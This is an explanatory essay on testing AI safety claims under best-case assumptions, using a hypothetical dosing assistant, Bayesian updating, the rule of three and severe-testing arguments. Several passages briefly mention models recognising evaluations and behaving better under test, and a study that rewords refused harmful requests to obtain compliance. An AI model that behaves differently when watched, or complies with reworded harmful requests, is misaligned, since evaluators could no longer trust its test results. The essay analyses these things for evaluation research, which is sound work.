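# Using Best-Case Assumptions to Refute AI Safety Claims

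## What is a safety claim, and what does it mean to assume the best case?

A safety claim is a statement that a given system, in a given use, will not cause a specified harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make such claims when they release a model, as do the makers of aircraft, reactors and medicines. One way to test such a claim is to assume every condition is favourable and see whether the claim still fails. A failure is strong evidence against the claim, since real conditions will rarely be better than those assumed. Passing is much weaker evidence for the claim, because real conditions may be worse.

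In medicine, a drug that does nothing for patients who take it exactly as directed will not start working when patients miss doses. Medical researchers use the word efficacy for how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, and effectiveness for how well it works in ordinary practice. In *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, Heather (2014) takes these definitions from a 1986 paper by Brian Flay and points out that a treatment must have efficacy to be effective, but that efficacy alone is not enough.

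A small model in *The Connection between the Averted Infections Ratio and the Rate Ratio*, a paper on trials of drugs that prevent HIV infection, shows why. The model assumes that at each exposure to the virus, a person has a protective level of the drug in the body with probability P. If so, the drug multiplies the risk of infection by 1 − ψ, where ψ is its efficacy. Otherwise, it gives no protection. On average, the drug multiplies the risk by P(1 − ψ) + (1 − P) = 1 − Pψ, so its effectiveness is Pψ. Since P cannot exceed 1, effectiveness cannot exceed efficacy, and a drug with zero efficacy is ineffective however carefully people take it. But a drug with 90% efficacy is only 45% effective if people have enough of it in their bodies at half of their exposures.

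A failure in ordinary practice is harder to interpret than a failure under ideal conditions. Heather discusses a large English trial of brief interventions, which are short conversations in which a doctor or nurse encourages a heavy drinker to cut down. One group of patients got a leaflet, another got the leaflet and five minutes of advice, and a third got the leaflet, the advice and twenty minutes of counselling. The groups did not differ at six or twelve months. One commentator concluded that the benefits seen in ideal trials do not carry over into practice. The investigators replied that most of the earlier evidence already came from realistic trials. Heather suspected that busy clinics had not delivered the advice as intended. The result is consistent with all of these views. If the advice had failed with trained staff and willing patients, most of these ways to explain the failure would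 have been ruled out.

*The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* notes, however, that a treatment can do better in practice than in its trials, because doctors and patients make individual choices that a trial forbids. In such cases, the trial's conditions are ideal for measuring the treatment's effect, but the treatment works better under other conditions. We can therefore infer failure in practice from failure under ideal conditions only if those conditions help the thing being tested.

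### Claims about "never", about rates and about methods

For example, a company might claim that its health assistant, a chat program, will never give dangerous dosing advice. The system is the current version of the assistant, the use is answering patients' questions about their own medicines, and the harm is advice that would take a patient who followed it above the safe maximum dose. If the company changes any of these, say by retraining the assistant or offering it to hospital pharmacists, it is making a new claim and needs new support for it.

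The claim that the assistant never gives dangerous advice is false if it gives even one dangerous answer within the stated use. The company could make a weaker claim, that the assistant gives dangerous advice no more than once in a certain number of answers. A single dangerous answer would not by itself disprove this, and how much it should lower confidence in the claim is a question of probability.

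A rate claim needs a threshold, a harm and a period of exposure, and published examples differ in all three. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a claim that sets the unacceptable level at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on the probability of catastrophe, but over a whole "deployment window", the period for which a developer is allowed to run the system. If that window lasted a year, their limit would be ten thousand times looser. Both papers offer their figures as illustrations, not as proposed standards, but a reader told only that a system is "acceptably safe" could not tell which limit the developer meant.

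The wording can also hide what kind of claim is being made. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to break the vague promise that a system won't cause a catastrophe into concrete ones, such as that its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) won't leave the server. These read like "never" claims, but under the paper's approach the probability of each bad outcome need only be acceptably low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this more explicit. The numbered claims in its August edition include that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely" in the company's models and that the expected harm from known misalignment (aims or behaviour the developers did not intend) is "low". One bad output wouldn't refute claims like these, though the right sort might weaken them considerably.

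Claims also differ in how many systems they cover. A company's claim that "this assistant never gives dangerous dosing advice" is about one system. The claim that "any assistant that has the correct reference sheet in front of it gives safe dosing advice" is about a method, so it covers every system anyone might build that way. If the company's assistant reads the correct sheet and still recommends an overdose, both claims are false. The same error by a competitor's assistant would refute only the claim about the method.

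In practice, an argument about one model often relies on a general claim about a method. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case, which concerns one system, from a safety framework, which is a developer's policy for all its frontier systems. A framework may include the rule that a model below a certain level of capability is safe to release. A developer can then argue that its new model is below that level, but according to Buhl and colleagues, it must also justify the level itself. A counterexample to the general claim therefore weakens every argument that relies on it, including arguments about models that have never misbehaved.

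### Safety cases, and what counts against them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its claims state what is supposed to be true, its evidence consists of things like test results or design records, and its arguments explain why the evidence is enough to support the claims. For the health assistant, the evidence might be its answers to a set of test questions, and the argument would have to explain why patients' own questions will resemble the test questions. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

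People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a published frontier AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reviewer can check that someone ran the tests and got the reported scores, and still not know why those scores should rule out such an attack.

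Safety cases were in use long before they were applied to AI. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s then reduced confidence in the older approach, in which manufacturers showed that their products followed a list of design rules. Critics said the rules gave manufacturers little reason to think through everything that might go wrong. Safety cases spread to aviation, defence and, later, autonomous vehicles. Most practitioners think they work, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and some critics think they mainly produce false confidence.

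Frontier AI developers now write safety cases or similar documents, or say that they plan to. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would put a model with capabilities it regards as critical on general release only after a corporate governance body had approved the model's safety case. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls for a safety case when a model reaches that level of capability. Anthropic's risk report sets out numbered claims and a core argument, though Anthropic does not call it a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

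Feakins and colleagues criticize much of the research behind this for treating a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong at release. Aerospace engineers also test engines, but their confidence comes largely from decisions they made throughout the design. If the criticism is fair, a frontier AI safety case relies unusually heavily on passed tests, so how demanding those tests were matters a great deal.

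A counterexample is a concrete case in which a claim or method fails. A patient may come across one by accident, or a researcher may construct one on purpose. The case must fall within the claim's scope. For example, if the health assistant gets the dose for a horse wrong, that is not a counterexample to a claim about patients asking about their own medicines.

A defeater is any reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case, so the term is broader than "counterexample". Suppose the company learns that its test questions and their answers were in the assistant's training data. The test scores are now much weaker evidence, even though nobody has found a counterexample by seeing the assistant give a dangerous answer. Developers sometimes list defeaters for their own arguments. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness, a model's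 ability to recognise that it is in a test, may be more common than the company believes. If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Whom does the assumption favour?

A best-case, or optimistic, assumption is more favourable to the safety claim than reality is likely to be. A worst-case assumption, which engineers call conservative, is less favourable to the claim than reality is likely to be. Both terms are defined relative to the claim, not the model, the developer or the user, and people who forget this can get the direction of an argument backwards.

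Whether an assumption is best-case depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a model has unlimited computing power and serves as a safeguard, a program that reads another system's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. If the claim is that no dangerous answer gets past it, the assumption is best-case, because the model can check every answer as thoroughly as necessary. The same assumption is worst-case for the claim that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, because unlimited computing power gives the model more chances to succeed at helping.

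Clymer and colleagues call arguments of this latter kind inability arguments, which claim that the system is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires. The developer assumes that the model is running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Testers then set it tasks that stand in for steps towards the harm, and fine-tune it (train it further) to do them, for example on demonstrations by people. These ideal conditions for the model are close to the worst case for the safety claim, so if the model still cannot do the tasks, the developer has gained real support for the claim. Google justifies such severe testing on practical grounds, because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the developer put into its risk assessment.

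A single safety case usually contains both kinds of assumption. The inability argument gives the model computing power and training, which makes the claim harder to defend. But it also assumes that the testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm, which favors the claim if attackers are in fact more inventive. Clymer and colleagues mention that a developer might assume companies with permission to fine-tune a model will obey the terms of service, which also favors the claim if some of them won't. "Conservative" therefore describes a single assumption relative to a particular claim, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the whole argument just because the best-known assumption is conservative.

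An assumption can support one safety claim about a system and weaken another. Attaching the correct reference sheet to every question makes it easier for the health assistant to avoid recommending an overdose by mistake. But if the company also claimed that the assistant could not help a poisoner work out a lethal dose, the sheet would make that claim harder to defend.

### The health assistant's first test

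The company's testers begin with the claim about dosing advice and make things as easy for it as they can. They grant it these conditions:

- Every question is clear. It names the medicine, the patient's age and weight, and anything else that affects the dose. Real patients leave things out, or ask about "the pink syrup".
- The correct reference sheet is attached to the question. In ordinary use the sheet might be missing, out of date or for a different strength of tablet.
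- No user is hostile. Nobody is trying to trick the assistant into a dangerous answer, as some members of the public surely will.

Each condition is a best-case assumption only because the planned use is less favorable than the condition assumes. If the company could prove that its software always attached the right sheet, the second condition would just describe the product.

Suppose the sheet gives a maximum of four tablets a day, and the assistant tells a patient to take six. A vague question, a missing sheet or a malicious user can't explain the error, because the testers removed all of those beforehand. Unless the testers attached the wrong sheet or misread the answer, the fault is in the assistant, and vaguer questions and worse sheets seem unlikely to fix it. The planned use surely includes clear questions like this one, so the "never" claim is already false.

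If the first report of a six-tablet answer had come from a patient at home, the company would have faced several possible causes and had no quick way to choose among them, like the doctors arguing over the alcohol trial. If the assistant answers every one of the testers' questions correctly, the company learns only that the assistant can read a dose off a sheet when someone asks politely and precisely. The company still has no evidence about how the assistant would answer a parent who writes at three in the morning, does not know the child's weight and has lost the box.

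## Why can one failure count for more than many passes?

One dangerous answer refutes the claim that the health assistant never gives dangerous dosing advice, but a thousand safe answers don't prove it, because the next one might be dangerous. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of a book he wrote in 1934. A universal statement implies something about each single case, and if that implication is false, the statement is false too, by a deductive rule called modus tollens. No deductive rule leads from single cases to a universal statement. Popper therefore held that passing a test supports a theory only for the time being.

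The asymmetry comes from the form of the statement, and it reverses for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry uses the example of unicorns, where failing to find one in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, one dangerous answer is enough to prove the claim that some question will get a dangerous answer out of the assistant, but no number of failed attempts can disprove it.

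Popper admitted that people can always evade a refutation, for instance by blaming a side assumption, and proposed that scientists rule out such evasions. He also disregarded results that nobody could reproduce, but Buchholz and Raidl (2022) point out in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* that he never specified what counts as reproducing a result. This matters for chat programs, which may answer the same question differently each time. If the testers have a reliable record of the six-tablet answer, the "never" claim is false even if the assistant gets the question right on every later attempt.

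The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) similarly argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal that a program has bugs but can never show that it has none. He reasoned from a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though one multiplication took only some tens of microseconds. Testers could check only a negligible fraction of the pairs and might miss whole classes of critical cases.

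The "never" is a slight exaggeration. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes that you can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite. But nobody can try every message a patient might type. Dijkstra's remedy was to prove a program correct from its internal structure. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, argued that this was out of reach for neural networks, the kind of program behind a chat assistant, so engineers had to test them from the outside. Some theorems rule out any purely behavioural test of whether a system has the aims its developers intended.

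### How far should each result move belief?

Popper denied that passing tests could make a theory even probable. But a company deciding whether to release a product needs some idea of how likely the product is to be safe, and it can use Bayes' rule to update that estimate after a test.

Suppose the company starts out 50% confident that the "never" claim is true. If it is true, there is still a 1% chance that the best-case test will report a failure, because a tester might attach the wrong sheet or misread an answer. If the claim is false, there is a 30% chance that the test will report a failure. The chance is no higher because many flaws would show up only with vague questions, missing sheets or hostile users, and the testers have excluded all of these. (The numbers are made up, but the pattern holds for many others.)

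If 1,000 assistants were in this position, 500 of them safe and 500 flawed, about 5 of the safe ones and 150 of the flawed ones would fail. Only 5 of those 155 failures would come from safe assistants, so a failure should lower the company's confidence from 50% to about 3%. Of the 845 assistants that pass, 495 would be safe, so a pass should raise confidence only to about 59%.

The same calculation is quicker with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. A failure is 30 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true (30% against 1%), while a pass is only about 1.4 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (99% against 70%). About ten passes would cancel one failure, since 1.4 to the tenth power is roughly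 30.

Even this is a best case for the passes, because it assumes ten independent tests, each with a 30% chance of exposing a flaw. Running the same test ten times would not meet this assumption. If the assistant's only flaw is that it guesses a child's weight when a parent leaves it out, it will pass every test whose questions state the weight.

Before the test, the company can't expect the result to raise or lower its confidence on average. If it could expect to end up more confident, it should already be more confident. A failure has a 15.5% chance of happening and would lower confidence by about 47 percentage points, while a pass has an 84.5% chance and would raise it by about 8.6 points. Multiplied by its probability, each change comes to about 7.3 points, so the two cancel and the average confidence after the test is still 50%. The changes would cancel whatever numbers we had chosen,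 so when a pass is much more likely than a failure, a failure has to move confidence much further than a pass does.

How much a failure counts against a claim depends heavily on the 1% chance of a false alarm. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) found that false alarms can be far more common than real failures. They collected safety claims from the published safety reports of two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They then reworded harmful requests to see whether a model that refused the original would comply with the new version. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but when people checked them, only 19 were real compliance with a request that was still harmful. Those 19 were enough to contradict six of the nine claims that the researchers could test this way.

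If the health company used a marking program with a 15% chance of wrongly reporting a failure during the test, a reported failure would lower the company's confidence only to about 27%. A failure is usually a single answer, so a pharmacist can check it against the sheet in a minute or two, but there is no comparable way to check a pass.

Someone also has to check that the failure falls within the claim. In one case from Moshood and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but complied with a reworded request about another, and complied again on all four repeats. The researchers count this against a statement in Anthropic's report that the model's behaviour does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The failure is real and reproducible, but the statement described results on a particular set of multiple-choice-style questions about bias, so Anthropic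 could reasonably answer that the statement did not cover requests for slurs.

### What does a clean record leave open?

Suppose the testers ask 300 questions and the assistant gets them all right. If it gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

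The clean record doesn't rule out a failure rate close to 1%, though the true rate could be well below that, or zero. At a rate close to 1%, the assistant would give about 10,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 questions without a failure. For the limit of one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration, they would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

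Published test sets for AI models are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 questions. One widely used set has 520 prompts. A model that gave a harmful response to 1 in 1,000 such prompts would still have a 59% chance of giving none on the whole set.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, and test questions often aren't. A tester who writes 300 questions from twelve templates learns less than one who writes 300 unrelated questions, because an assistant that can handle one question from a template can probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 questions count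 as about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, but more careful methods also raise the limit.

Asking each question only once causes a different problem, because the model may answer differently the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from the model Llama 3.1 8B with the majority result over 20 answers to the same prompt, and the two agreed only 92.5% of the time. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of a model's failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. For such small numbers, the exact upper limit on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than the approximation 3/n. If the health assistant answers one question safely three times, the upper limit on its failure rate for that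 question is still 63%. After 50 safe answers, it's about 6%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a similar formula to certify control programs that learn by trial and error.

For a best-case test, the biggest gap is between the test and ordinary use. Kaur points out that a clean record puts no upper limit on how often the system fails in practice unless we assume some link between the test questions and real ones. The health company's 300 questions were all clear and came with the right sheet. The 1% limit applies to questions like those, so the assistant could still be wrong a fifth of the time when patients leave out their weight.

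Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a cautious limit can mislead people who use it in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits.

The alternative is to start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the test finds no failures. After the same 300 clean tests, two standard priors meant to express ignorance, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, give expected totals of about 3,300 and 1,700 dangerous answers per million. A company with real information about similar assistants should use it, but a reviewer will want to see where it came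 from.

### What if the claim allows some failures?

Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's asymmetry does not directly extend to claims about probabilities. If the company claims only that the assistant gives dangerous advice at most once in 10,000 answers, no finite run of answers strictly contradicts the claim, because an assistant that meets this standard could still, with very bad luck, fail several times in a row.

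Still, one failure in 100 tests would be surprising. At the claimed rate, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. This is strong evidence against the claim, but it doesn't refute it. The probability that the claim is true depends on the alternatives, so it isn't necessarily 1%. If the only alternative is a rate of 1 in 100, a single failure is about 37 times as probable under the alternative, and a company that was 50% confident in the claim should end up less than 3% confident. If the only alternative is 1 in 5,000, twice the claimed rate, the failure is only about twice as probable, and the company's confidence should fall from 50% to about 34%.

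The next step is to keep testing. If the claim is true, the chance of two or more failures in 100 tests is about 1 in 20,000, so a second failure would be hard to explain as bad luck.

A failure also gives a lower limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were below about 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing any failure in 100 tests would be less than 5%. The 95% lower limit is therefore about 1 in 2,000, five times the rate the company claimed. If the testers' conditions really do make the assistant's job easier, its failure rate in ordinary use should be at least as high as in the test, so the lower limit applies there too. The upper limit from a clean record doesn't carry over, because the failure rate in ordinary use may be much higher than in the test. A best-case test is therefore much better at showing that a rate is too high than that it is low enough.

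The number of tests matters as much as the number of failures. In 100,000 tests, an assistant that met the claimed rate exactly would fail about ten times. If it failed only once, the result would support the claim.

Kaur argues, more surprisingly, that when harm is fairly common, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure. The example compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts. A clean record favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because even at 0.5% we would expect two or three failures. So in this example both results are evidence of safety, and the clean record is the stronger of the two. With 520 prompts and one rate double the other, a failure counts against safety and a clean record still outweighs it only in a narrow range, when the higher rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 per 1,000.

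Kaur's figures support the usual view for harms with very low rates, the range that matters most for catastrophes. If the question is whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or half that, 520 clean answers change the odds by less than 1%, while one failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

### When is a pass good evidence?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for passing a test that had little chance of finding a flaw. In her view, a pass supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires both that the result agree with the claim and that the claim would very probably not have passed so well if it were false.

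One of her examples is a model that researchers at Duke University built to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given patient. More than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. A student later revealed that the researchers had removed over half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted the model best. The model could hardly have failed a check on that data. When researchers at another cancer centre used the same methods but kept the test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

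The health company's best-case test isn't severe, even though the company hasn't hidden anything. A flawed assistant has a 70% chance of passing, because the testers have removed most of the situations in which flaws would appear. Popper measured severity differently. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) gives Popper's formula, which divides the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true by its probability given background knowledge alone. For a pass in the company's test, this is 99% divided by 84.5%, or about 1.17, where 1 would mean no support. The pass therefore gives the hypothesis little support on either philosopher's account.

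The company could make the test severe by claiming only that the assistant can read a maximum dose off a sheet. Clear questions with the sheet attached are the right test of that claim. A few hundred varied questions would probably catch an assistant that often misreads sheets, so a clean record would be good evidence for the narrower claim.

The company could instead keep the original claim and make the test harder, with vague questions, outdated sheets and users who try to trick the assistant. Suppose the harder test catches 95% of flawed assistants and still has only a 1% chance of failing a safe one. A pass would then raise confidence from 50% to about 95%.

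The testers have to stay within the planned use, because assistants that are safe in ordinary use will also start to fail if the tests go far beyond it. Suppose 40% of safe assistants and 95% of flawed ones fail such a test. A failure would lower confidence only to about 30%, while a pass would raise it to about 92%, so the company would learn more from a pass than from a failure.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, designed a test with this reversed pattern. It checks whether an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's race. The test is designed so that algorithms without this property rarely pass, so a pass is real evidence of the property, while a failure to pass is inconclusive. In a trial on university admissions, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race.

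Reviewers also need to know how many tests the company ran. Suppose it tried five independent sets of best-case questions and reported only a set with no failures. A flawed assistant with a 70% chance of passing each set would pass at least one of the five 99.8% of the time, so the reported pass is almost no evidence against a flaw. Mayo argues that likelihood ratios miss this problem because they depend only on how probable the reported data are under each hypothesis. A Bayesian could answer that the data include how the company chose what to report, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. Under either approach, reviewers would have to ask the company about the other four sets.

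Testers can find out how severe a test is by trying it on something with a known flaw. In Mayo's example, she weighs herself before and after a trip, and three different scales all show that she has gained about four pounds. She knows the scales can detect a change of this size because they all register the extra three pounds when she holds three copies of her one-pound book. The health company could do something similar by training a version of the assistant to make a particular mistake, such as confusing two tablet strengths, and counting how often its test catches the mistake. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and reports that laboratories routinely build them but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

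Knowing this figure can save a lot of testing. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a skilled team that can draw out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails to do so with a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to get as much evidence, if they were trying to tell whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The team's whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts it tries, because each attempt builds on the last. If the model can recognise that it is being tested and behave better, the team will catch it less often than it caught the positive control, so a pass will be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

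## When does failure under ideal conditions carry over to real ones?

The six-tablet answer refuted the claim that the health assistant never gives dangerous advice, but it does not show how often the assistant does so. Most real questions are vaguer than the testers', so the company needs to know whether the assistant does at least as badly on them. The usual assumption is monotonicity, meaning that more favourable conditions never make a safe system unsafe.

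### From the best conditions to worse ones

With monotonicity, the inference goes as follows:

1. Rank conditions by how much they favour the claim. A question with the correct sheet ranks above the same question with an outdated sheet, and a friendly user ranks above a hostile one.
2. Assume monotonicity. If the assistant is safe under one set of conditions, it is also safe under any set that ranks higher.
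3. Suppose the assistant is unsafe under the best conditions. Then it can't be safe under worse ones, because monotonicity would make it safe under the best conditions too.
4. Check that ordinary use ranks below the test conditions. If it does, the assistant is unsafe in ordinary use.

The same reasoning applies to rates. If the rate of dangerous answers never rises as conditions improve, and it is 5% under the best conditions, it must be at least 5% in ordinary use.

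The fourth step can fail because some sets of conditions can't be ranked. Suppose the testers attach the right sheet but also recruit people to trick the assistant, while ordinary patients are honest but often have no sheet. The test is easier in one respect and harder in another, so failing it doesn't imply failing in ordinary use. To be sure the test is no harder than ordinary use, testers have to make every condition at least as favourable as it will be in practice.

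The company also has to rank conditions by something other than the results, such as the accuracy of the sheet. If it ranked them by how often the assistant gave dangerous answers, monotonicity would be true by definition. But the company would then have to measure the failure rate in ordinary use to know where ordinary use ranked, and once it had done that, it wouldn't need the best-case test. When the ranking doesn't depend on the results, monotonicity is a factual assumption about the assistant, and it could be wrong. Other researchers make similar assumptions about systems instead of conditions. For example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects methods that fail for simple minds to fail for complex ones.

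Monotonicity doesn't have to hold exactly. Suppose the company's tolerance is 1% and the assistant gives dangerous answers 5% of the time under the best conditions. Even if ordinary use lowered the rate by three percentage points, it would still be 2%, twice the tolerance. A rate of 1.2% in the test would be much less informative, because a small reduction in ordinary use could bring it under 1%.

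### What if designers had unlimited resources?

Monotonicity is easier to defend when the claim is about what anyone could build. Suppose the company wants to build a new assistant that gives dangerous advice at most 1% of the time, with limited computing power and training data. Removing both limits gives a relaxed problem, meaning one with fewer constraints. Every design the company could have built before is still available, along with many others, so the lowest achievable rate of dangerous advice either falls or stays the same.

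If the lowest rate with unlimited resources is 5%, no design with limited resources can do better, and the company can't meet its tolerance. If the lowest rate is 0.5%, the company still doesn't know whether it can meet its tolerance. The design that achieves 0.5% may need more computing power than exists, and the best limited design might get no lower than 4%.

This version needs no evidence about how any particular system behaves. If D is the set of designs available with limited resources and D′ is the larger set available without limits, the minimum over D′ cannot be higher than the minimum over D. This requires only that designers can leave the extra resources unused. An engineer can meet this condition by switching off excess computing power, but a finished system that behaves worse with more computing power can't switch any of it off.

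John Wentworth (2020) uses the relaxed-problem argument in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* to decide which parts of AI alignment deserve attention. (Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended aims.) Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles doesn't need to plan around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but in an electric car the charging stations might determine the route. Computing power and data are becoming more abundant, so Wentworth treats them like petrol stations and looks for the problems that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

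Wentworth also treats predictive power as easy to get, since we know in principle how to make the best possible predictions with unlimited computing power. In commercial machine learning, the hard part is usually turning what the client wants into a prediction problem. The health company could have the same difficulty. With unlimited data, it could train a program to predict which answer each patient would rate most highly. If patients prefer reassurance to warnings, the highest-rated answer will sometimes be dangerous, and more accurate predictions won't help.

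Wentworth added in a comment under the post that a problem isn't necessarily hard just because one algorithm with unlimited resources runs into it. Designers of such a system may use any algorithm, so they can avoid the one that fails. If one unlimited assistant gives dangerous answers 5% of the time, the lowest achievable rate is at most 5%, and another design might bring it close to zero. The relaxed-problem argument requires every permitted design to fail. Testing designs one at a time can establish this only if there are very few of them. Otherwise, it takes a proof that covers all of them, such as computer scientist Aran Nayebi's theorem about the resources needed to reach agreement on many objectives.

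### Chess on an unlimited computer

The researcher Abram Demski, commenting on Wentworth's post, named an earlier essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky as the standard reference for this style of argument. Yudkowsky calls it unbounded analysis, which means working out what a program would do with more computing power than any physical computer could supply. His main example is chess.

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, while nothing in a chess position determines the player's next move.

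In a 1950 paper on computer chess, Claude Shannon showed how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by trying every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish it. The chess computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, after several further discoveries about how to search efficiently.

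Shannon's solution for an unlimited computer gave little indication of how soon a real computer would play chess well. Failure to find a solution for an unlimited computer is more informative, because any chess program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't describe a solution even for an unlimited computer are confused about what the task involves.

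But Poe's mistake shows why that conclusion shouldn't be taken too far. Poe concluded that a chess program was impossible because he couldn't describe one, but he just hadn't thought of searching through the moves. Researchers who can't think of a way to align an AI system even with unlimited resources may also have overlooked a method. Wentworth therefore says only that such a problem is a good candidate for a hard one.

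### What else could explain a failed test?

A defender of a safety claim can often blame a failure on something other than the claim. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in the early twentieth century, and *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) explains its logic. Some hypotheses can be refuted on their own. Kepler's first law, for example, states that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and enough observations of a planet off any such ellipse would refute it. But Newton's laws of motion and gravity predict a planet's orbit only when combined with side assumptions, such as that no forces other than gravity act on the planets. If the theory T and the side assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O turns out to be false, then T or A is wrong, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

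Astronomers twice had to make this choice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from its predicted position. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves about 41 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and general relativity later explained the discrepancy, so this time the error was in Newton's theory.

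The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example of someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none when they look. They might give up that belief, or they might decide that they are on a different street or even hallucinating. Duhem thought scientists had to use good sense to choose between such revisions. The entry argues that this may not help much, because positing an unseen planet explained Uranus's orbit but not Mercury's.

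Best-case tests help because the testers can make the side assumptions true. The health company's testers wrote a clear question and attached the right sheet, which made A true, so they could conclude that T is false. The astronomers didn't know whether A was true, because Le Verrier could only guess how many planets there were.

In a thought experiment, the author can stipulate the side assumptions, so nobody can dispute them, whereas testers of a real product may overlook one. Suppose the company's software cuts off sheets after the first page, and the maximum dose is on the second. A defender could fairly say that the language model never received the limit. But if the company claimed that the whole product was safe, that claim still fails, because the product includes the software.

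Best-case tests also give defenders a new excuse, that the ideal conditions themselves caused the failure. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, a failed test lowered the company's confidence in its claim from 50% to about 3%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the ideal conditions would make any assistant fail, including one that is safe in ordinary use. The probability of failure is then about 11% if the claim is true and 37% if it is false, so the company's confidence falls only to about 23%.

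### Resources that also help the hazard

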